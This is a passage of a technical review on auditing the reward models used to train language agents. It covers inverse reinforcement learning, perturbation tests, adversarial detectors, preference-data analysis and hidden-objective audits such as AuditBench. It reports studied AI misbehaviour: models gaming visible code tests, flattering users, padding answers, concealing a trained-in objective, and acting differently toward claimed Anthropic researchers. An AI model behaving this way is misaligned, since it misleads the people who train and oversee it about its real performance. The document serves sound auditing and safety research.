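Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, adapted the margin method of Abbeel and Ng. They trained two small language models to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. Then, without the classifier, they looked for weights on the hidden vector that would score the trained model's non-toxic outputs above toxic outputs from before the training. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, used the same kind of weighted sum, but computed a probability distribution over the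 weights instead of a single set of weights. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, used a whole network instead of a weighted sum. For each prompt, they gave the network one answer from the trained model and four from the original, and trained it to pick out the trained model's answer.

The percentages these studies report measure different things:

| Study | Language models | What the percentage measures | Result |
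|---|---|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues | 70 and 410 million parameters | Sentences correctly classified as toxic or not | 84.2% and 88.5% |
| Bou and colleagues, toxicity | One and eight billion | Pairs in which the trained model's answer scores higher | 75.2% and 77.3% |
| Bou and colleagues, helpfulness | One and eight billion | Same | 72.5% and 72.9% |
| Beigi and colleagues | Seven billion | Pairs ranked as by the true reward model | 83.8% to 87.8% |

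Bou and colleagues also tested smaller models, down to 70 million parameters. Beigi and colleagues repeated their experiment with five reward models. The correlation between the inferred and true scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, although their abstract gives only the highest figure. The correlation was lowest for ArmoRM, perhaps because the model weights its attributes differently for each prompt.

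Joselowitz and colleagues report that their inferred rewards classified sentences slightly better than the original reward did. This is useful for building a toxicity filter but less useful for an audit, because the auditor wants to find the original reward's mistakes, and a reconstruction that is more accurate than the original must have failed to reproduce some of them.

They also trained new language models on the inferred rewards. In the 70-million-parameter model, the original training had lowered the probability of toxic text from 12.4% to 6.7%, and training on the inferred reward lowered it to 6.2%. In the 410-million-parameter model, the original training had lowered it from 23.7% to 22.2%, and training on the inferred reward lowered it to 22.3%. The close match in the larger model is weak evidence, because the original reward had hardly changed that model's behaviour.

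### How much the answers leave open

In theory, a language model's answers reveal more about its reward than a driver's actions do. The whole answer is a single action with no next state, so potential-based shaping can't move reward from one step to another. Under the maximum entropy formula that Beigi and colleagues use,

reward = β × log(probability after training / probability before) + a constant for each prompt,

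where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting. Suppose training raises the probability of one answer from 20% to 60% and lowers that of another from 10% to 5%. The first has tripled and the second has halved, so their rewards differ by β × log 6, or about 1.8β. The constant cancels within a prompt, but it prevents comparisons between answers to different prompts.

In practice, nobody can measure the probability of every possible answer, and many rewards fit a limited sample. Joselowitz and colleagues saved the inferred reward after each of 60 rounds of training. Eight of these rewards classified sentences about equally well, but some mainly penalised toxic text while others mainly rewarded harmless text. The researchers see this variety as an advantage, because a user can choose the reward that suits the task. But it makes auditing harder, because the language model was trained on only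 one reward and the auditor can't tell which of the eight is closest to it.

Bou and colleagues try to narrow the possibilities by adding data in five rounds. In a one-billion-parameter model, a reward inferred in a single round ranked 76.0% of pairs correctly, slightly more than the 75.2% after five rounds. But a language model trained on the first-round reward learned to write meaningless fragments with no toxic words, such as "Edit. And". Training on rewards from the second round onward produced coherent answers. Accuracy on existing answers evidently didn't show which reward was safe to optimise.

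The researchers measure the remaining ambiguity by the volume of the set of plausible weights. The logarithm of that volume fell from −196 after one round to −897 after five. Despite this large drop, the range for a single weight narrowed by only about 16% on average, if there is one weight for each of the 2,048 numbers in this model's hidden vector. A narrow range also doesn't show that the weights are correct. If the true reward isn't a weighted sum of these features, more data can narrow the range around the wrong weights, as with the robot arm that had no feature for a cup's angle.

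Bou and colleagues also inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and checked whether the program was less certain about the resulting texts. It was less certain about the affected text than about clean text in 86% to 88% of comparisons, while a toxicity classifier did little better than chance at telling them apart. However, the uncertainty of a weighted sum grows whenever the features take unusual values, so the test shows that the program can flag unfamiliar text, but not that the reward depends on the keywords.

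Beigi and colleagues test their inferred rewards by training new language models on them. GPT-4 preferred the new models' answers to the originals' in 45.8% to 49.2% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no overall preference. This is good evidence that the inferred reward explains the original training. But the new models started from the same point as the originals, and the reward might not work as well from a different one. Finn and colleagues had already found, with a robot, that a cost function can work where it was learned and fail elsewhere.

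They then split the inferred reward into sparse features and looked for ones that were unusually active in examples of reward hacking. They found 22 such features for overlong answers, with labels such as "unnecessary caveats" and "redundant restatement". Using these features, they could tell a padded answer from a normal one 88% of the time, compared with 79% for a simple rule based on length. The method needs about 100 to 500 examples of each kind of hacking, so it can help explain a problem someone has already noticed but is unlikely to reveal a new one.

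### What an auditor could conclude

Suppose an auditor suspects that a company's reward model favors answers that agree with the user. Each method could support a different conclusion:

| Method | What the auditor could conclude | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the score | Which blocks add to the score of an agreeing answer | Whether those blocks respond to agreement |
| Replacing a block's output | That the score of this answer depends on the block | Whether the block carries a preference or just passes on the text |
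| Named attributes | How much each rating counts for this prompt | Whether the "helpful" rating itself rises with agreement |
| Sparse features | That a feature active in agreeing answers has a positive weight | Whether the feature responds to agreement or to something that accompanies it |
| Token search | That "yes" outscores every other one-word answer to a given question | Whether the same happens in longer answers |
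| Inverse reinforcement learning | That a reward for agreement would explain how training changed the answers | Whether another reward would explain the change equally well |

The choice also depends on what the company will share. Nadaf points out that no tool of this kind can analyse the leading laboratories' private reward models from outside. Inverse reinforcement learning doesn't need the reward model, but Beigi and colleagues' version needs answers from the language model before and after reward training. The company would therefore have to give the auditor access to the earlier model as well as the finished one.

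## Testing and repairing the reward models of language agents

Engineers found many faults in driving and robot rewards without reading any parameters. They changed an input and watched the score, ran a planner and looked at the result, searched the demonstrations for mistakes, or corrected the machine while it worked. Developers can use all of these methods on the rewards of language agents, and some of those rewards are easier to read than a neural network.

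### How developers reward an agent

Wang and colleagues describe two alternatives to a reward model trained on people's choices between answers. An AI judge can replace the people, often using a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. For a question about a medicine, a rubric might give two points for the correct dose and one for naming the main side effect. Anyone can read the rubric, but another language model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, so that model's blind spots become part of the reward.

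For mathematics and programming, developers often use a *checker*, a program that compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the agent's code against tests. A checker doesn't favour long or flattering answers, but it usually scores only the result, so a lucky guess gets the same reward of 1 as a careful derivation.

Developers also add several signals together. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *HERALD*, studied an agent that searches a collection of passages, answers a question and cites its sources. Its reward was

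The language agent's reward, R, is a weighted sum of three terms that raise it and four that lower it: R = 1.15 × answer quality + 1.05 × support from sources + 0.30 × output rules − 0.04 × tool cost − 0.80 × invalid actions − 0.55 × hacking rate − 0.004 × length.

The hacking rate is the fraction of seven warning signs that appear in the agent's work. One such sign is a citation of a passage that doesn't exist. Like the reward for Abbeel and Ng's simulated car, the rate is a weighted sum of named features, and a reviewer can misread it in the same way.

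### Changing one thing and comparing the scores

Michaud and colleagues removed a goal block from an image to find out what a reward network responded to. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) did something similar with text in *Reward Auditor*. They took pairs of answers in which one was known to be better and used the sigmoid formula to calculate how confidently a reward model preferred the better one. Then they changed the text and calculated the confidence again. Five types of change affect the prompt, including typing errors, extra spaces around punctuation and an irrelevant web link. The other five affect the answers, including synonyms, added formatting and translation into another language.

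Some drops in confidence will occur by chance. If a change had no systematic effect, each pair's confidence would be as likely to rise as to fall. The program therefore flips the signs of the differences at random B times, counts the number of times c that the result is at least as extreme as the real one, and calculates

p = (c + 1) / (B + 1).

Suppose a change lowers the confidence by 0.10, 0.10 and 0.05 on three pairs and raises it by 0.02 on a fourth. Of the 16 ways to assign plus and minus signs to these four differences, two give a total drop at least as large as the real one, so a drop this large would occur by chance one time in eight. Four pairs are too few to rule out chance at the usual 5% level. Testing ten changes at that level raises the risk of at least one false alarm to about 40% if the tests are independent, so the researchers use a stricter threshold.

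They also report an effect size, the average drop divided by the standard deviation of the drops. An effect size of 0.5 can mean an average drop of 5 percentage points with a standard deviation of 10, or an average drop of half a point with a standard deviation of 1. It measures how consistent the drops are, but not how many rankings they reverse.

Zang and colleagues tested 26 reward models. They write that in ordinary conversation, 21 failed when either prompts or answers were changed, but their table shows only 15 with significant drops for both. It shows 22 with at least one significant drop. Translation lowered the confidence of all 22, and synonyms lowered the confidence of 20. ArmoRM, the model with named attributes, withstood every change to the prompt, but changes to the answer had effect sizes of 0.35 for synonyms and 0.50 for translation. The reward models were much more stable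 on mathematics and code than on conversation and safety.

A significant drop in a reward model's confidence isn't always a fault. If a clumsy synonym spoils the better answer, the model should become less confident. Zang and colleagues describe the altered answers as equivalent in meaning, but later attribute the large effects of synonyms and translation to changes in the core of the meaning. It is hard to change only one property of a text, unlike deleting a block from an image, which leaves everything else in place.

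The absence of a significant drop can also mislead. One of the four models that passed had effect sizes of up to 0.192, while one of 0.109 counted as significant for another model. The correction for multiple tests may explain this, but a developer choosing between the two models should compare their effect sizes as well as whether they passed.

To test whether the audit predicts training results, the researchers picked five reward models with low measured risk and five with high measured risk. They used each one to train two language models, one on clean data and one on changed data. GPT-5 compared the two models' answers, with instructions to ignore style. The higher the measured risk, the worse the model trained on changed data did, with a rank correlation of −0.881. This is encouraging, although choosing reward models from the two extremes tends to raise a correlation. The training data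 also had the same kinds of changes as the audit, so the result doesn't show that the audit predicts other failures, such as rewarding flattery.

### Optimising the reward and reading the answers

Abbeel and Ng judged their learned rewards mainly by watching a car drive using those rewards. The equivalent for a language agent is to train a model on the reward and read what it writes. This can reveal faults that a fixed set of answers doesn't because, as Wang and colleagues explain, strong optimisation pushes the model towards answers that were rare in the reward model's training data, where its scores are least reliable.

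In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), Beigi, Jin and colleagues made this search deliberate. They kept a reward model fixed and trained two networks against each other. The attacker is a language model that tries to get high scores. The detector reads the reward model's final hidden vector and estimates whether an answer is genuinely good or exploits a flaw. The attacker earns

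reward + λ × log(detector's probability that the answer is genuine),

minus a penalty for drifting too far from normal language. Since the logarithm is very negative when the detector is suspicious, the attacker has to look for flaws that the detector doesn't yet recognise. The detector then trains on these.

The researchers then trained a new language model, multiplying each reward by the detector's probability raised to a power of 2 or 3. If two answers both score 0.9 and the detector gives them probabilities of 0.89 and 0.21, a power of 2 changes their rewards to 0.71 and 0.04.

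The table gives the results for a model with eight billion parameters:

| Measure | Before reward training | Ordinary training | Reward model retrained on the attacker's answers | Training with the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in when a user wrongly disagrees | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Length of summaries, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Code that games the visible tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
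| Code that passes hidden tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

Ordinary training made the model solve more programming problems but also cheat far more often. A developer who looked only at the last row would have been satisfied. Even with the detector, the model gamed the tests nearly five times as often as before reward training.

Auditors need to read high-scoring answers because the score alone can't separate good answers from exploits. Among 1,000 answers with high rewards, the average reward was 0.91 for genuine answers and 0.89 for exploits. The detector gave genuine answers an average probability of 0.89 of being genuine, and exploits 0.21. This may overstate its accuracy, because the genuine answers came from the same collection as its training examples. Its accuracy also depends on which exploits the attacker has found. Detectors trained on exploits involving flattery or length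 did little better than guessing at recognising exploits in code.

The timing of the inspection matters too. Beigi and colleagues report that with flattery, the reward and the model's true performance rose together for a long time before separating, whereas in the coding task they separated early and abruptly. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, found a similar pattern in a simple simulation with a faulty checker. Training improved correctness when 10% of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, but reduced it from the beginning when 50% were wrong. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, so a short trial run would have made the training look safe.

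A reward made of readable parts needs the same test. In *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025) trained a small model to solve school mathematics problems with Prolog, a programming language that derives answers from stated facts and rules, so that a person could check each step. They rewarded correct results, valid syntax and the right format, and the model reached 89.9% accuracy with up to 20 tries. But it learned to reason in ordinary text and use Prolog only for the final calculation. For a problem about three boxes of 12 pencils, such a program might contain little more than 3 × 12, with nothing about boxes or pencils.

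The researchers then added rewards for the program's structure and reduced them for answers written directly into the program. With one set of instructions, the share of properly structured programs rose from 49.6% to 94.7%, but accuracy fell. Mellgren and colleagues call the original behaviour a form of reward hacking. It was mild, since the answers were correct, but the model had removed the structure that would have made them easy to audit.

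### Finding the votes behind a bad preference

Some faults in a reward model come from the votes used to train it. Silver and colleagues could see from a recorded drive that the operator had turned back at a dead end. But a preference dataset may contain hundreds of thousands of unexplained votes, so developers need a way to find the ones worth checking.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, take each pair of answers, convert both into lists of numbers that represent their content, and subtract one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder rewrites this difference using 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A language model describes each feature in words. The researchers then estimate how it affects the vote:

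P(A wins) = sigmoid(a + b × feature + c × difference in length).

The length term prevents a feature from looking important only because it accompanies longer answers. On average, the features improved on guessing by 67% as much as an ordinary reward model did. In a separate check, 60.4% of the reasons people wrote for their votes matched at least one active feature, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

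In votes from LMArena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers, the method found that refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Many of the refused requests were for toxic content. A reward model trained on these votes picked the safe answer in only 8.9% of safety tests, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest and retrained the model, which then picked the safe answer 46.2% of the time, with no significant loss on other tests.

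This small repair produced a large improvement, although the model still failed more than half of the safety tests. The reversed votes reflect the researchers' judgement rather than the visitors'. Developers may have good reason to overrule people who vote for dangerous answers, just as an engineer may forbid a positive weight on collisions, but they should then describe the result as partly hand-written.

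Other features need more interpretation. In another dataset, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that people probably rejected these answers because the topic was irrelevant to the question. But a reward model might learn to penalise the topic everywhere, even in answers to questions about the environment. The votes are right in this case, so reversing them would be a mistake. Developers would do better to add pairs in which the topic is relevant.

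Votes can also be inconsistent because raters have different preferences. Reddit users tended to prefer answers with jokes, while raters for another dataset disliked them. Within a single dataset, an estimated 18% of raters preferred paragraphs to bullet points, against the majority. A filter that deletes votes the reward model fails to predict would remove this minority's preference along with careless votes. Silver and colleagues' filter for off-road drives had the same weakness.

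*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) instead compresses a preference dataset into a short list of written principles. Such a list is easier to discuss than a table of features, but when Movva and colleagues applied both methods, the principles did not capture the votes against refusals.

### Repairing a reward before training

In *HERALD*, Liu and colleagues tested the search agent's reward before using it for training. They took recorded answers, made one dishonest change to each, and checked whether the reward fell. Deleting the agent's searches always lowered it, and so did citing a passage that doesn't exist. But replacing a citation with a real passage that the agent had never retrieved sometimes raised it. When they tried up to eight replacements and kept the highest-scoring one, the reward rose on 6.66% of 593 questions.

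The original reward already penalised the agent for citing a passage it hadn't retrieved. This was one of the seven warning signs in the hacking rate, so the penalty was 0.55 / 7 ≈ 0.08 points. The largest gain from the trick was 0.81 points. The penalty had the right sign but was far too small, like the collision weight of the nice driver in Abbeel and Ng's simulator.

After Liu and colleagues added a further penalty of 1.2, they found no more successful replacements. They tested 593 questions, so the true success rate is probably below 0.5%. With half the added penalty, 3.2% of the replacements still succeeded. A developer can find a large enough penalty by calculating the largest gain from the violation, much as Knox and colleagues calculated how severe a crash penalty has to be.

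A stricter reward with more penalties did worse, with 3.37% of replacements succeeding. One of its penalties took away 0.8 points if the agent cited a passage that wasn't on the benchmark's list of useful sources. If the original citation wasn't on the list, a dishonest replacement could remove that penalty. In one case, the change in reward was

original reward: +0.81

with the one added penalty: 0.81 − 1.20 = −0.39

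with the stricter reward: 0.81 − 1.20 + 0.80 = +0.41.

A reviewer can find the fault only by adding up the terms for a particular pair of answers. Each penalty looks reasonable by itself, and the reviewer would probably assume that more penalties make the reward safer.

The team then trained one agent with the original reward and another with the repaired one. With the repaired reward, the share of citations that supported the answer rose by about 2 percentage points, but the added penalty applied to only 18 of 58,368 recorded attempts. The training method compares eight attempts at the same question and subtracts their average reward, so a penalty that applies to all eight has no effect. This happened in two of the seven groups that contained a violation.

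Changes to five groups seem unlikely to have improved the citations so broadly. Liu and colleagues trained only one agent with each reward, so the difference may be due to chance variation between training runs. In the final tests, the agent with the original reward never cited an unretrieved passage, while the agent with the repaired reward did so seven times in 3,840 attempts, so Liu and colleagues don't claim that the repair reduced this violation. They have good evidence that they fixed the reward, but little evidence that this changed the agent's behaviour.

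### Checking a sample of accepted answers

Repairing a reward model before training fixes only the faults that someone has found. Moya and colleagues prove that no one can find the rest from the training record alone. Suppose a checker tests only the last two digits of a longer answer. The answers, scores and updates would be the same whether or not the earlier digits mattered, so no program can tell from them which answers are wrong. Someone has to supply outside information, for example by checking some accepted answers in full.

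During training, their method makes the language model less likely to give the wrong answers that these audits found. This alone could also make correct answers less likely, because the same parameters produce both. The method therefore leaves out the part of each change that would affect how often the checker accepts an answer. If the checker then accepts fewer wrong answers, it accepts more correct ones, because its overall acceptance rate stays the same.

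The researchers tested this on a model with half a billion parameters. It had to replace digits according to a rule, and the checker looked only at the last two. Each prompt also contained a wrong answer with the correct last two digits, which the model could copy:

| Accepted answers audited | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| One quarter | 95.2% |
| All | 97.2% |

Without audits, the checker accepted 99.4% of the answers, so the reward indicated almost perfect performance.

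The result for one quarter is striking, but the task had a single, very common kind of error. About 30% of the examples that the model learned from before reward training contained it, so even a small sample would include many cases. A real agent can make many different errors, some of them rare, and a quarter may still be too much to check. For a training run as long as the one in *HERALD*, checking a quarter could mean examining nearly 15,000 attempts. The method also assumes that the audits are correct, which is easy to ensure with digits but much harder with a legal argument.

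### Looking for a hidden objective

In all these studies, the researchers knew roughly what they were looking for. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) set a harder test in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They gave a language model the objective of exploiting flaws in reward models and trained it to conceal this. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. Three of the four found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

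This shows that auditors can discover such an objective without knowing it beforehand. Four attempts at one model are too few to estimate how often auditors would succeed, and a team can't repeat the exercise once it knows the answer. *AuditBench* therefore replaces the people with an AI investigator and uses 56 models with 14 different hidden behaviours. Some of these concern rewards, such as inserting weaknesses into reward functions a model writes for users. The investigator gets ten guesses and succeeds if one of them describes the behaviour.

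The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation. The best additional tool, which gives the model the beginnings of many texts to continue without the usual conversation format, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read the model's internal numbers helped less. One of them found features about programming problems and their test cases in a model that secretly wrote fixed answers to such tests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles.

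How the researchers had hidden a behaviour affected the investigator's success at least as much as the choice of tools. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs with the easiest group of models and 22.2% with the hardest. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by the standards of 2026, so stronger models would probably do better. But Sheshadri and colleagues note that they trained each behaviour into the model separately and explicitly. An objective that develops gradually from a flawed reward might be more spread out and harder to find.

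### Where the comparison with machines breaks down

Abbeel and Ng could list the positions of a car because everyone agrees on what a lane is, but nobody has a similar list of what makes an answer good. Movva and colleagues partly fill this gap with 47 features that predicted votes. Three outside researchers found all 47 understandable and 41 of them helpful. But Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, because their method is unlikely to detect whether an answer is right. Their list covers tone, format and subject well, but an auditor also needs to know whether the reward favours true answers over false ones.

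Helicopter engineers could also simulate a flight before risking the machine, but an agent's next situation depends on what a user types or a website returns, and no equation predicts either. Developers can edit recorded sessions, as Liu and colleagues did, but a recording doesn't show how the agent would have continued after the change. They can also have a language model play the user. In *AuditBench*, a program called Petri turned 106 short instructions into such conversations. When the investigator had the transcripts, it identified models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. For models with a hidden concern for animals, the transcripts reduced the number of successful runs from 60 to 37, partly because the investigator relied on them instead of exploring for itself. Simulated users therefore help mainly with situations that someone thought to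 include. They are also harder to correct than the Stanford team's simulator, which could be compared with the next flight, because two real users may react differently to the same answer.

Another objection is that a language model in training actively finds flaws in its reward. Planners do this too, as with the driving reward that scored crashing halfway above staying parked. The difference is partly scale, because a simulated car has five actions and a language model has more possible answers than anyone could test. But the language model also changes as it learns. Moya and colleagues show that training tends to reinforce wrong answers more strongly the more of them there are among the accepted answers. Auditors may therefore learn little about the last day's answers from auditing the first day's. Training an attacker, as Beigi and colleagues did, helps auditors anticipate some of these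 problems, and regular audits during training can catch more.

Crusher's planner used the cost map on every drive, so a corrected cost changed the route at once. A language agent's reward normally shapes it only during training, so correcting the reward doesn't change an agent already in use. Retraining may not change the behaviour much either, as *HERALD* illustrates. However, some of the reward's checks can still be run after training. An agent's log records whether it retrieved a passage before citing it, so a developer could check this for every answer before a user sees it. A check that compares the answer with a known solution can't be used this way, because there is no known solution when a real user asks.

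Unlike a helicopter, a language model might behave differently because it is being tested. One group of models in *AuditBench* gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic, and behaves normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely noticed this by talking to the models. When a tool made the models write the user's side of a conversation, they produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator found the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs with two of these models. A reward model that developers keep fixed gives the same answer the same score in an audit as in training, so they can test it directly even when they have reason to doubt that the trained agent is behaving as it normally would.
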